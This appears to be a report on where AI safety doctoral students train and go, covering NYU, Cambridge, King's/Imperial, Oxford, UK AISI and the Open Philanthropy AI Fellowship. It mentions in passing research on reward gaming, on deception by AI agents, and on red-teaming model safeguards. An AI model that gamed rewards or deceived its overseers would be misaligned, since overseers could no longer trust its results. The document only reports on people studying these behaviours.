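With Bowman at Anthropic, others had to do more of the daily supervision. In early 2023, the NYU Alignment Research Group advertised a *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment*. The person hired would lead or oversee projects with help from junior students and staff. Candidates needed four years of published research and mentoring experience. The post paid at least $90,000 a year and was offered one year at a time. Shi Feng, a postdoc whom Bowman supervised jointly with the NYU professor He He, later became an assistant professor at George Washington University.

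Students also learned from one another by writing papers together. Four of Bowman's doctoral students, Angelica Chen, Nikita Nangia, Jason Phang and Phu Mon Htut, helped write a 2022 paper on a hand-built test for social bias in question-answering models. The paper had eight authors, including He's student Vishakh Padmakumar. Chen and Phang worked with Padmakumar and Bowman again on a paper about language models that contradict themselves when reasoning in several steps.

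Some students had long placements elsewhere. Chen spent about seven months at Google Research in 2021 and ten at Google Brain from June 2022, so she was away for much of the first year of Bowman's leave. In his fifth year, Phang was also a research lead at EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open language models, according to Underline's *Jason Phang*. Students with outside mentors and collaborators had other people to turn to when their professor was busy.

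### Who took over

In April 2024, NYU Center for Data Science's *People* listed Bowman as a supervisor of four current doctoral students. Htut was already among the alumni. The list covers only data science, and Bowman also held posts in linguistics and computer science, so he may have had other students.

| Doctoral student | Started with Bowman | Other supervisors | Latest post |
|---|---|---|---|
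| Phu Mon Htut | before the leave | Kyunghyun Cho | unknown |
| Nikita Nangia | before the leave | none named | unknown |
| Jason Phang | before the leave | Cho, Krzysztof Geras | OpenAI (probable) |
| Angelica Chen | before the leave | Cho | unknown |
| Jacob Pfau | autumn 2022 | He He | Resolution, a safety non-profit |

Only Pfau started after Bowman had left for Anthropic, and he had probably accepted his place before then, since American departments usually make offers in the spring. So nobody in the table clearly applied to NYU after Bowman left.

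The handover seems to have been smooth. Bowman said he would keep advising research at NYU during his leave, and four of the five students had a second supervisor. By early 2026 the data science centre's website listed Cho as Chen's only supervisor and He as Pfau's, although the biographies underneath still mentioned Bowman. Nangia is the exception, as the centre names only Bowman as her supervisor. She was still on the student list in April 2024, almost two years into his leave, and NYU Center for Data Science's *Nikita Nangia* now lists her as an alumna, so she seems to have finished without a replacement supervisor.

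Official lists are a poor guide to who did the supervising. Phang's entry names three professors, but in his fifth year he described himself as Bowman's student. Chen names only Cho on her own website, though she published several papers with Bowman. The lists do show that most students had someone at NYU who could take formal responsibility for them.

In NYU's *Advising and Admissions*, Bowman wrote that he was not recruiting students, visitors or staff for 2023–24 or 2024–25, and he suggested that new applicants try other members of the alignment group. When he introduced the group, he had expected it to take "another couple" of doctoral students in the next application round. Any who came would probably have needed a main supervisor other than Bowman.

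The group continued after he left, but it is hard to tell who leads it. When NYU (2026) announced in July that Microsoft had given the group $25,000, it named the leaders as Bowman, He and Mengye Ren, another NYU professor. But Bowman dates his own leadership to 2022–24, and in Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* he writes of the time "when I was active at NYU". His account is easier to believe, because the university is slow to update its information about him. In September 2026 its data science centre still listed him as on leave "through at least Spring 2025".

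Ren, He and the rest of the language group can still supervise students now that Bowman has left. For example, He and the linguist Tal Linzen supervise Haolin Yang, who is working on how to understand and control the internal mechanisms of language models. The group had five lead professors in early 2023 and now lists six, including Bowman.

### Following the supervisor to Anthropic

None of Bowman's five students is known to have joined him at Anthropic, but the destinations of three are missing, so up to three could have.

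Phang probably went to OpenAI. The entry *Jason Phang* in LLMpeople, an independent directory, lists him as a research scientist there and was last reviewed in March 2026. The entry alone would be weak evidence, but dblp, a database of computing papers, lists two 2025 papers he co-wrote on how chatbot use affects emotional wellbeing, one of them specifically about ChatGPT.

While still a doctoral student at NYU, Pfau worked in government as a research scientist at UK AISI, according to MATS's *Jacob Pfau*. He worked there on scalable oversight, the problem the alignment group had been set up to study. In June 2026 he appeared on the founding team of Sequent (since renamed Resolution), an alignment research organisation started by people from UK AISI and the non-profit Timaeus. His latest post therefore counts as a safety non-profit, but a year earlier it would have counted as government.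 It isn't clear whether he has completed his degree, so he has no first post yet under the counting rules used here.

Bowman's students would have had an advantage in applying to Anthropic. He said he could refer only people who had worked with him directly for several months, which most of his doctoral students would have done and few other applicants would. He also encouraged readers of his introductory post to consider jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, arguing that if these companies were hiring for safety, it was worth making sure they succeeded.

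Even if one of the missing three were at Anthropic, this would be weak evidence that the student had followed the supervisor there. He He stayed at NYU, and three doctoral students she supervised or co-supervised finished in 2024. One went to Anthropic, one to Google DeepMind and one to Meta. Evidently, NYU students who worked on language models could reach frontier labs without a supervisor who had gone there first.

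A company also can't award a doctorate, so Bowman's students had to finish at NYU. Students have more reason to follow a professor who moves to another university. The NYU data science centre has examples from outside AI safety. When the machine-learning professor Andrew Wilson left Cornell for NYU, at least two of his doctoral students, Polina Kirichenko and Sam Stanton, transferred with him. Kirichenko had just completed her first year. A student that early loses little by changing university, whereas someone with a half-written thesis may prefer to stay and talk to the supervisor by video.

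### Krueger at Cambridge

Krueger made this second kind of move, from one university to another. He finished his doctorate in Montreal in 2021 and set up a group at Cambridge at about the same time. The grant record *David Krueger* lists $200,000 awarded in February 2021 for the group's computing. One argument for the grant was that a professor running a safety lab could produce "a steady pipeline of new safety researchers". Another was that the group had fewer than two GPUs (the chips used to train AI models) per member and none of the latest kind.

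Krueger told prospective collaborators that the group worked on deep learning and alignment. Its interests included reward gaming, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and how large models generalise from their training to new situations. He explained his motives in the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger*, where he called the risk from advanced AI an unprecedented problem of global coordination and doubted that technical research would be decisive. An applicant would have known that he cared about policy as well as machine learning.

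He soon acted on those views. In 2023 he became a research director on the founding team of UK AISI, and in 2024 he left for Montreal. By that December, Mila's page *David Scott Krueger* listed him as an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and a core member of Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute where he had trained.

He was at Cambridge for about as long as a British doctorate takes. A student who began in autumn 2021 would have been close to finishing when he left, but one who began in 2023 would have had two or three years to go. Losing a supervisor at that stage is harder in Britain than in the United States, where a student can change groups midway, as Shah did.

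Krueger's doctoral students at Cambridge included Lauro Langosco and Usman Anwar. Anwar was still at the university in 2024, when he mentored for the ERA Fellowship, a short research programme. According to ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors*, he studied how language models learn from examples in their prompts, and held fellowships from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. That money did not depend on Krueger's grants, but Anwar would still have needed a thesis supervisor.

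Both men's latest posts are unconfirmed, so they count as unknown. It is also unclear how many doctoral students were in the group when Krueger left, so the percentage who went to each destination can't be calculated. There is no sign that either man transferred to Montreal. Krueger did begin supervising doctoral students there, as Mila listed at least one with him in March 2026, but that student could equally well be a new recruit.

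The group also trained people who were not yet doctoral students. Thomas Bush studied philosophy, politics and economics as an undergraduate, then took a master's in machine learning at Cambridge. He worked as a research assistant in Krueger's lab alongside Anwar and Stephen Chung, took a short fellowship at MATS, and is now doing a doctorate at Oxford. He might have chosen Oxford anyway, but when a professor leaves, research assistants lose the obvious next step of staying on as doctoral students in a group that already knows their work.

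### Jobs and computing against lost places

Students can benefit when a supervisor moves to a company or a government body, because the supervisor can recommend them to the new employer and knows which problems matter there. Moving also makes sense for the supervisor, because academic groups can rarely study the most capable models from the inside. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, one interviewee describes a common feeling among safety researchers that work is "less relevant if you don't have model access".

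Computing is scarce even at a well-equipped university. Bowman's 2023 advertisement for a postdoc offered access to more than 30 high-end GPUs "on a good day", plus some cloud computing, but the postdoc would have shared these with other groups. Microsoft's $25,000 gift to the alignment group would cover less than two-thirds of the median nine-month stipend for a research assistant at a private American department.

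Organisations outside universities can raise far more than university groups. Resolution, Pfau's new employer, will receive $108 million from Coefficient Giving, and another $52 million if it meets conditions on hiring and computing needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The largest recorded grant to CHAI from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was a little over $11 million. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Like Bowman and Krueger, one of its founders, Daniel Murfet, left a university job that let him train students, giving up tenure to work on alignment.

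This doesn't prove that the two departures helped the students left behind. Pfau's government job matched the subject he had worked on at NYU, but there is no evidence that Bowman's position at Anthropic helped him get it. Phang's skills would have interested OpenAI even if Bowman had stayed.

The loss of doctoral places is easier to estimate roughly. If Bowman would otherwise have taken two students a year, in line with the "couple" he had expected the group to take, two years without recruiting would mean four fewer students. At the national median of 5.7 years for completing a doctorate, they would have graduated in about 2029 and 2030, so the loss cannot appear in counts of graduates in 2026.

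Four is probably too high for NYU as a whole. Ren, He and others may have admitted people Bowman would have supervised, and a department with a fixed number of places will usually fill them, though the replacements may not work on safety. Bowman also wasn't short of interested people. When someone proposed a New York organisation to find talent for his lab and handle its logistics, he replied that other things were holding the lab back for the time being. He didn't name them, but his own time is a likely one.

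Both professors have continued to mentor through MATS. This is quicker to set up than a doctoral group, and a mentor can do it while working at a company, but the placements last months and don't lead to a degree.

A long leave and a resignation also affect the department differently. Bowman is still officially an associate professor at NYU, which makes it easy for him to return but may discourage the university from hiring someone else in his field. Krueger's departure freed a post at Cambridge, which the university could fill with a specialist in any subject. Montreal gained a safety supervisor when Krueger moved there, but in 2025 he founded Evitable, a non-profit that aims to end the race to build superintelligence. He is on leave from the university for 2026 and is not accepting new students.

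## Doctoral training in London and Oxford, and posts in government

Krueger's doctoral students at Cambridge depended on one professor. A centre for doctoral training is less fragile because it has several years of public funding, many supervisors, and classes that continue if a supervisor leaves. King's College London and Imperial College London ran such a centre for safe AI from 2019. Oxford students mostly work under a single professor, much as Berkeley students do. Oxford has closer ties to UK AISI, though mostly through people who joined the institute before finishing a doctorate.

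### A yearly intake in London

The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence (STAI CDT) grew out of a £100 million programme from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder. King's College London's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* announced the centre in February 2019. UKRI paid for five yearly intakes starting in 2019, according to Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence (STAI)*, an entry in a directory of British research centres. The doctorate lasts four years, and students register at King's or Imperial depending on their main supervisor.

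For 2022 entry, Meroño Peñuela, a researcher at King's, advertised 12 fully funded places. The last of the five intakes had 20 students, according to STAI CDT's *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fifth cohort* (2023). Some of the 20 may have been "aligned" students, who join the classes and events but are funded elsewhere. A King's College London advert for a 2025 place gave a total of more than 60 students across the five cohorts. That is three times as many doctoral students as CHAI listed in September 2026.

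According to STAI CDT's *Apply Now*, applicants for 2024 entry had to rank up to three projects from a list, or propose their own, and write a three- to four-page research proposal for their first choice. A selection committee considered the applications, and supervisors of the preferred projects could interview candidates. The centre normally expected a first-class degree in computer science or a related subject, but not publications. A student with good grades and no research record would have had a better chance there than at a group where applicants often already have a paper from an internship.

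Students on the 2024 places received a tax-free stipend of about £21,200 a year, tuition fees, and at least £2,500 a year for research costs. International students could make up no more than 30% of the intake, whereas most new computer science doctoral students in American departments come from abroad. A much larger proportion of the centre's students could therefore stay and work, without a visa, in the country where they trained.

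STAI CDT's *PhD programme* describes a good deal of shared teaching, covering technical subjects, the ethics and philosophy of AI, and how to present research to the public. Students also do a group project and a hackathon with companies, and go on a yearly retreat. Partner companies offer placements and sponsor some projects. BT, the telecoms company, jointly funded one of the 2024 places, which paid an extra £2,000 a year and included the chance of a placement there.

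All this teaching makes it hard to hold a job. The centre thought that anyone working more than three days a week would struggle to take part, and said that UKRI recommends no more than six hours of paid work a week for students it funds. A student would have had trouble working at UK AISI during the doctorate, except on a placement.

### What the centre means by "safe"

STAI CDT's *Training the next generation of experts* calls an AI system safe "when we can provide some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour", and trustworthy if the average user can have well-placed confidence in it. The centre concentrated on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge and rules explicitly, for example as statements in logic. Explicit models are attractive because people can read them and sometimes prove things about them.

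Formal verification, the method behind such proofs, differs from testing because it covers every input in a defined range. Suppose a very small classifier takes two numbers, a and b, and recognises a stop sign whenever 2a − b is above zero. An engineer wants to know whether small changes to an image, which move a anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, could ever make it miss the sign:

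- lowest possible score: 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5
- highest possible score: 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1

The score is always above zero, so no change within those ranges can make the classifier fail. Testing a thousand images would not guarantee this. For a neural network, a verifier can compute bounds like these layer by layer. The bounds tend to widen from layer to layer, so the verifier may be unable to prove something that is true, and large networks require a great deal of computation.

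A proof also guarantees only the property that someone wrote down. It is easy to state mathematically that a label doesn't change, but hard to state that an assistant doesn't mislead its user, which is closer to what worries people about language models. The London syllabus gives students a strong idea of what a guarantee would look like, but such guarantees are mostly unattainable for the models that frontier labs sell.

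Only some of the students profiled by STAI CDT use symbolic methods. Omar Adalat uses temporal logic, a way of writing rules about what may happen over time, to stop a learning system from taking unsafe actions. Basak Kocaoglu uses logic to study reward hacking, also called reward gaming. Nathalie Kirch instead studies the internal workings of language models, as frontier labs also do, and other students predict crime in London or apply language models to teaching. As at CHAI, a count of everyone who passed through the centre would include people whose work has little to do with the risks of advanced AI.

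### Thirteen names and one destination

STAI CDT's *Theses* lists ten people who passed their final examination: one in 2023, four in 2024 and five in 2025. Patrick Henriksen's thesis on verifying, training and repairing neural networks is close to the centre's original plan. Francis Rhys Ward's thesis is on defining and measuring deception in AI agents, a problem that safety researchers at companies also study.

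The list is incomplete. In separate news items, STAI CDT congratulated Mackenzie Jorgensen and, in August 2025, Avinash Kori on defending their theses, which brings the total to at least 12 graduates. If the first three intakes had about 12 students each, about 36 people would have reached the end of their four years by late 2025. Some of the other 24 were probably still writing up, and others may have graduated without being added to the centre's website.

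The thesis list gives no employers. The only next job confirmed so far is that of Richard Willis, who is not among the twelve people on the list. He was due to start as a postdoc in June 2025, according to STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025), on a project about how groups of AI agents cooperate, led by Yali Du of King's. UK AISI was funding the project as one of 20 in a grant scheme for "systemic" AI safety.

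| First post | Number | Possible share of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| University | 1 | 8–100% |
| Frontier lab | 0 | 0–92% |
| Other company | 0 | 0–92% |
| Safety non-profit | 0 | 0–92% |
| Government | 0 | 0–92% |
| Unknown | 12 | |

The table has too many unknowns to show whether graduates of the London centre go to different places from CHAI graduates. Personal websites and professional profiles would probably fill most of the gaps, since the doctorates are recent and the thesis titles are distinctive.

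Willis counts under "university" because a university employs him, but his funding comes from UK AISI, a government body. Through grants like this, UK AISI can shape what safety graduates work on without hiring them. A postdoc on such a grant may be more useful than a government job to a graduate who wants an academic career, because it leaves more freedom to publish.

### What replaced the centre

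The 2023 intake was the last that UKRI paid for through the centre. King's and Imperial tried to extend it by bidding for a new centre in "Safe, Trusted and Responsible" AI, led by Elizabeth Black of King's. Their bid was one of 32 outline proposals that UKRI (2023) invited to the next stage. In it, they repeated the case for symbolic methods, arguing that systems which learn from data are harder to explain and to check for safety. But they also promised to train students in both approaches and in hybrids of the two, which suggests that the original emphasis on symbolic AI had become harder to defend by then.

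The King's and Imperial bid failed. In October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, UKRI announced £117 million for 12 centres, and theirs was not among them. The centre continued on a smaller scale. It advertised at least four aligned places for 2024, and STAI CDT's *Apply Now* for 2025 offered one place starting that June, on a project about auditing AI writing assistants. The centre did not fund any of these places itself.

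King's College London has since started a doctoral programme under the name of the failed bid. King's says the programme builds on the earlier centre, with supervisors from computing, digital humanities and law, and does not mention Imperial as a partner. Students can still apply to King's to work on safe AI, but the publicly funded centre that took 20 people in one year has stopped recruiting on that scale.

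The closest national replacement is at York, where one of the 12 new centres trains students in the safety of autonomous systems. It will take 12 students a year for five years, in subjects from computer science to law and economics, according to the University of York's *Sociology to play lead role in multidisciplinary centre for doctoral training*. In an unusual selection process, the university removes names from the first applications, then invites the best candidates to a group event where staff assess how well they work together.

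York's idea of safety comes from engineering. Its proposal gave the example of a cancer screening system that has to adapt to different regions without putting patients at risk or treating some groups worse. Graduates with that training should suit hospitals, carmakers and regulators. Fewer of them may be suited to testing frontier language models, although testers there also need to ask what evidence would justify calling a system safe.

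Another of the 12 centres, at Edinburgh, covers responsible language technology and planned to train more than 50 students. It listed DeepMind, Meta and Google among the partners that would offer internships or other help. Language models are its main subject, so it may send more people to frontier labs than York does. The first students at all 12 started in 2024–25, so on a four-year course most will graduate in 2028 or later.

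### One supervisor at Oxford

Yarin Gal leads the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML). The group's research ranges from astronomy and medicine to AI safety, with a long-standing interest in getting models to recognise when they don't know something. In 2024 the group released code for a method of detecting invented answers. It asks a language model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates how spread out they are:

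H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. If ten answers all mean "Paris", H is 0. If five mean "Paris" and five mean "Lyon", H is about 0.69, a sign that the model may be guessing. H doesn't prove that any single answer is right or wrong, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time also scores 0. But the method works on models that are much too large to verify, so it is reasonable to use when the alternative is no check at all. Two of Gal's doctoral students, Jannik Kossen and Lorenz Kuhn, worked on the method.

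OATML's *Group Members* lists 15 former doctoral students, not counting associate members. They spent a median of five calendar years in the group (2018 to 2023, for example). British doctorates are usually shorter, so either Gal's students take longer than most or some remained members after finishing. The time safety students take to reach the job market may differ less between the US and Britain than the official degree lengths suggest.

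Intakes are less regular than in London. In October 2026 OATML listed 13 doctoral students, again excluding associates. Five had started that year, one in 2025 and two in 2024. They are funded by scholarships, companies and Oxford's own centres for doctoral training, so the two models overlap. A student can take a centre's shared classes and still do their thesis in Gal's group.

The group's list of former students doesn't include their jobs, but its list of talks shows that Clare Lyle was at DeepMind, a frontier lab, in February 2026 and Tim Rudner was at the University of Toronto in October 2025. Others are easy to identify from other sources. Aidan Gomez, for example, co-founded the AI company Cohere while he was a student. None of these three went into government, and the jobs of the other 12 former students are unknown.

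Safety graduates are harder to count in Philip Torr's group in Oxford's engineering department, the Torr Vision Group, which dates from 2005 and worked on computer vision before it took up AI safety. It has between 25 and 30 people at a time, according to the University of Oxford's *Computer Vision and Machine Learning*. The group lists 56 graduated doctoral students, starting with Pushmeet Kohli, who later became a research leader at Google DeepMind. Many of them finished before the group worked on safety, so counting them all would mostly measure where computer vision graduates go. A useful count would need their thesis topics as well as their jobs.

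### From Oxford to UK AISI, and back

The clearest link between Gal's group and UK AISI is Xander Davies. He studied computer science at Harvard, where he founded a student AI safety group, and then joined the institute's founding team. There he set up the team that tries to break the safeguards on frontier models, according to OATML's *Xander Davies*. He began his doctorate under Gal and Sadie Creese in 2024. MATS's *Xander Davies* describes him as both a student and the leader of the institute's red-teaming group.

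Davies went from government into a doctorate, the reverse of what one would expect from a training pipeline. The arrangement lets him write a thesis about systems that few academics can examine closely, and Oxford gives him a supervisor and a degree. It depends on an unusually flexible doctorate, and the London centre's rules on paid work would have made it very difficult.

Gal has also worked in both academia and government. A biography on an event page from UCSP, a university in Peru, describes him as the institute's director of research and an Oxford professor. It is undated, but it uses the name "AI Safety Institute", which the government dropped in February 2025. Davies therefore had a supervisor who knew his employer first-hand and didn't need to be told why much of his work was confidential.

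Benjamin Bucknall, a third case, is a doctoral student in engineering at Oxford who studies the technical side of AI governance and was until recently a technical adviser at UK AISI, according to MATS's *Benjamin Bucknall*. Torr works in the same department, but that does not establish that Bucknall is his student. No one from Torr's group has a confirmed post at UK AISI.

### Why government could hire them

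Governments had almost no jobs for researchers who wanted to test frontier models before 2023. In 2023 the British government set up a task force, which it turned into the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit. The civil service employed few people who could run experiments on large models, so the institute had to recruit them from universities and companies.

UK AISI could not have recruited its technical staff on ordinary civil service pay. Even in the United States, government pays computing researchers much less than industry does, and frontier labs pay far more than most of industry. UK AISI pays its technical staff an allowance on top of the standard salary, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

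Access to models and computing power probably matters more to a researcher choosing between the institute and a postdoc. Companies have let UK AISI test some models before release, and it can use large public supercomputers, whereas Bowman's NYU group had to share its GPUs. A researcher testing a new model's safeguards can do more at the institute than at almost any university, though some of the results may stay secret.

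The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency best known for measurement and technical standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025, when the Trump administration shifted the center's focus towards national security and American competitiveness. It also tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. Many federal jobs require US citizenship, which reduces the number of doctoral graduates it can hire.

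The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has more legal power. It oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, under which the Commission can demand information from companies and fine them. A safety researcher there may spend less time on new experiments and more on deciding whether a company's evidence is good enough. Commission jobs normally require citizenship of an EU country. Most British graduates of the London centre or Oxford therefore can't easily join the American or the European body, so UK AISI is the main government employer open to them.

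### How long people stay

Including the two people from Cambridge and NYU discussed earlier, five have a confirmed role at UK AISI:

| Person | Role at UK AISI | Doctorate at the time | Next or latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Research director, 2023 | Finished in 2021 | University of Montreal, 2024 |
| Yarin Gal | Director of research, undated | Finished long before | Oxford professor |
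| Xander Davies | Founding team, then red-teaming lead | Started in 2024, after joining | UK AISI and Oxford |
| Jacob Pfau | Research scientist | In progress at NYU | Resolution, 2026 |
| Benjamin Bucknall | Technical adviser | Unclear | Oxford doctoral student |

Three of the five have left. Krueger returned to a university after about a year, Pfau joined a non-profit, and Bucknall is a doctoral student. None went to a frontier lab, so these cases don't support the idea that people take government posts mainly as a route to company jobs.

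They are a poor sample for testing it, though, because all five have strong university ties, which is why they appear on the pages of academic groups and mentoring programmes. The sample would miss an engineer who joined UK AISI from a company and left for Anthropic two years later. Such moves are probably common, because attacking a model's safeguards takes the same skills that companies need to improve them, and companies pay more.

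Non-profits may compete with UK AISI for researchers as seriously as the labs do. Pfau and others from UK AISI were among Resolution's founders, and its grant lets it offer research jobs outside government and the companies. If more donors fund organisations on that scale, the institute could lose its more senior researchers even if none of them joined a lab.

UK AISI was founded in 2023, so nobody can have made a long career there yet. Davies comes closest to a lasting government career, though he combines the job with a doctorate. The others whose dates are known stayed for perhaps one to three years, or worked there part-time alongside a university post.

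This pattern also means that the usual statistics on first posts miss almost all work in government. All five have worked in government, but a survey of first posts would so far have recorded none of them there. Krueger's first job was at Cambridge, Davies and Bucknall are still students, and Pfau may be too.

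## The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship, 2018 to 2022

Between 2018 and 2022, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, spent about $8.9 million supporting 41 students through its AI Fellowship, the first large doctoral fellowship aimed at the long-term effects of AI. The funder picked students wherever they were studying, whereas the groups at Berkeley, New York, London and Oxford each train students in one place. Few of the early fellows described their work as AI safety when they won the fellowship, so the funder was in effect betting that money, freedom and good company would draw some of them towards the subject.

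### Terms and selection

Full-time doctoral students in any country could apply, whatever their topic within AI. *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), a notice in the University of California, Santa Barbara's GradPost, gives that year's terms. Fellows received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research costs, and full tuition and fees each year through the fifth year of the doctorate. The stipend was higher than the $37,000 that the National Science Foundation's fellowship pays now.

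The terms were slightly looser a year later. The fellowship offered up to five years of support, which could be renewed after that (Bergal, 2021, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*). Students who already had funding could also apply if the fellowship's mission and community appealed to them. This is unusual for a funder, because a student with another grant gains much less from the money.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, the funder looked for strong academic records, technical knowledge and careful reasoning. Applicants also had to be interested in making AI's potential long-term effects on the world the focus of their research. Students who had never published on safety could meet this last criterion, since only interest was required.

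Open Philanthropy thought AI might eventually change civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had, probably for the better but with significant risks. In a text on alignment research, it said it wanted methods that would make even very capable systems "robustly try to do what their designers intended". But it didn't require fellows to work on such methods. They had a "broad mandate" to decide for themselves which research was most valuable and to act on their conclusions.

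The freedom was limited in practice because fellows still needed their supervisor's approval for a new topic and had to publish work that would impress an employer. Those who changed subject in their third or fourth year would have had to build a new publication record in the time left.

### Numbers and money

The table shows the earliest totals on record for each class. Open Philanthropy did not publish the number of applicants for 2022.

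| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Acceptance rate | Total | Per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | over 180 | 3.9% | $1.135m | $162,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | over 175 | 4.6% | $2.325m | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | over 380 | 2.6% | $2.3m | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 5 | over 397 | 1.3% | $1.3m | $260,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | unknown | unknown | $1.84m | $167,000 |

The true acceptance rates are slightly lower because the applicant numbers are minimums. Over the first four classes, the funder accepted 30 of more than 1,130 applicants, or about 2.7%. Applications more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, but the class grew only from eight to ten, then halved in 2021. Perhaps the extra applicants were weaker or less interested in long-term effects, or the funder may have decided to spend the money elsewhere.

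The cost per fellow depends mostly on how many years each had left and what the university charged. The stipend and research money alone come to $250,000 over five years. If the 2018 terms were like those of 2020, the 2018 average of $162,000 per fellow would cover little more than three years, before fees. Three of the seven 2018 fellows were at Oxford or ETH Zurich, where doctorates are shorter than in the United States. Seven of the eight fellows in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* were at American universities, and that class cost the most per fellow.

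The 2022 figure is also low because the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five of the 11 fellows. If the $1.84 million is Open Philanthropy's share alone, it paid for the equivalent of eight and a half full awards, at about $216,000 each.

Two of the totals later changed. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of Open Philanthropy's money, listed the 2018 total as $1,135,000 in *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, and it later rose to $1,245,000. This change is easy to explain, because the funder had warned that all its totals were estimates that depended on tuition and exchange rates. The change to the 2021 entry is harder to explain. Good Ventures' earlier version lists five fellows and $1.3 million. Open Philanthropy's later version, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class*, lists "four" fellows and $1.0 million but still includes five biographies.

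The later version gives no reason for the changes. The $300,000 cut is larger than that year's average award, so it looks like an entire fellowship rather than its last year or two. Both changes would make sense if someone declined the award or gave it up almost immediately. An editor could have corrected the totals and forgotten to remove the biography. The table and the total of 41 include all five because the page doesn't identify anyone as having dropped out.

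### What the fellows worked on

Catherine, an Open Philanthropy employee who gave only her first name, wrote in an online discussion that the fellows were mostly not early-career "AI safety" researchers. The biographies on the funder's own pages support this. Of the 30 for 2018 to 2021, only five mention making AI systems safe or aligning them with human values or preferences: those of Felix Berkenkamp, Siddharth Karamcheti, Smitha Milli, Dan Hendrycks and Collin Burns.

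The other fellows worked on many areas of machine learning. Noam Brown used game theory to build poker programs, Cody Coleman tried to make models cheaper to train, and Michael Janner wanted machines to solve problems as flexibly as people do. A larger group worked on subjects close to safety, such as making models robust to hostile inputs or explaining their decisions. Aditi Raghunathan, for example, looked for mathematical proof that a system would stay reliable under attack.

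Counting words in biographies is crude and leaves out Ethan Perez, who wanted to train systems to answer questions that people cannot. Ordinary training needs people to supply or check the answers, so Perez was working on much the same problem as the "sandwiching" experiments at New York University. Adding him would still leave a large majority of the first four classes outside the field.

In the 2022 class, by contrast, seven of the 11 biographies mention safety or alignment. Some of the change probably reflects vocabulary, since "alignment" had become a more common word by then, but the joint funding explains much of it. The seven include all five fellows whom the Future of Life Institute helped fund, but only two of the six whom Open Philanthropy funded alone. Another of those six, Adam Gleave, studied adversarial attacks and how machines can learn human values, which is clearly safety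 research even though his biography uses neither word.

### Five fellows with two funders

The five were Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein, Usman Anwar and Zhijing Jin. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* marks them with asterisks as "Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellows" and describes their funding as split equally between the two organisations. "Postdoctoral" must be a mistake, since all five were doctoral students or about to start their doctorates. The Future of Life Institute runs a doctoral fellowship named after Buterin.

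The Future of Life Institute limits its *Technical PhD Fellowships* to students who plan to work on AI existential safety, meaning research to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Open Philanthropy asked for an interest in long-term effects but did not restrict the research topic. A committed safety student with a strong academic record could win both fellowships, and sharing the cost let each funder support more people.

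The arrangement also means that adding up the doctoral fellows in the two programmes counts five people twice. Anwar's two fellowships, for example, which he held while studying under David Krueger at Cambridge, were one package with two sponsors.

### A community of people who often knew each other

Open Philanthropy hoped to use the fellowship to build a community with "a culture of trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence". On its pages for the first four classes, it also promised gatherings once or twice a year. It kept the sentence about culture on the 2022 page but left out the gatherings.

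A student in Toronto or Lausanne whose department had nobody else interested in long-term risk might have learned more about the subject from one weekend meeting with other fellows than from a year at home. Fellows who became professors could also admit students who shared the interest. By 2020, Chris Maddison of the 2018 class was helping to supervise a newer fellow, Dami Choi, at the University of Toronto, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class*.

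But the biographies show that at least 24 of the 41 fellows shared a doctoral supervisor with another fellow. Moritz Hardt, then at Berkeley, supervised or co-supervised four: Milli, Lydia Liu, Frances Ding and Meena Jagadeesan. Yarin Gal supervised Aidan Gomez and Clare Lyle at Oxford, and Krueger supervised both of the Cambridge fellows. More than half of the fellows (23) were at Berkeley or Stanford.

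A few departments attract a large share of the strongest applicants, so a committee that ranks people by academic excellence will keep choosing from them, even if the funder favoured no particular professors. Still, the fellowship probably formed fewer new connections than attendance at its gatherings would suggest. It might have added more by choosing isolated students, though their applications would often have looked weaker.

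### Where the first 25 went

The 25 fellows of 2018 to 2020 received their awards six to eight years ago, so nearly all should have finished their PhDs. No one seems to have published a list of their jobs. The pages of the funder and of the Berkeley and Oxford groups give later jobs for only four. Milli first took a university postdoc and is now at Meta. Lyle was at Google DeepMind in February 2026, Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, and Maddison was at Toronto.

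At least nine others are well known enough to place without a dated page. Brown worked at Meta and moved to OpenAI in 2023. Perez and Alex Tamkin joined Anthropic. Raghunathan and Max Simchowitz became professors at Carnegie Mellon, and Peter Henderson and Lydia Liu became professors at Princeton. Gomez co-founded Cohere, and Coleman co-founded Coactive AI, which makes software for searching images and video. Without dated pages, these posts are less certain than the first four, and people at companies in particular may have moved again, so the table counts them separately.

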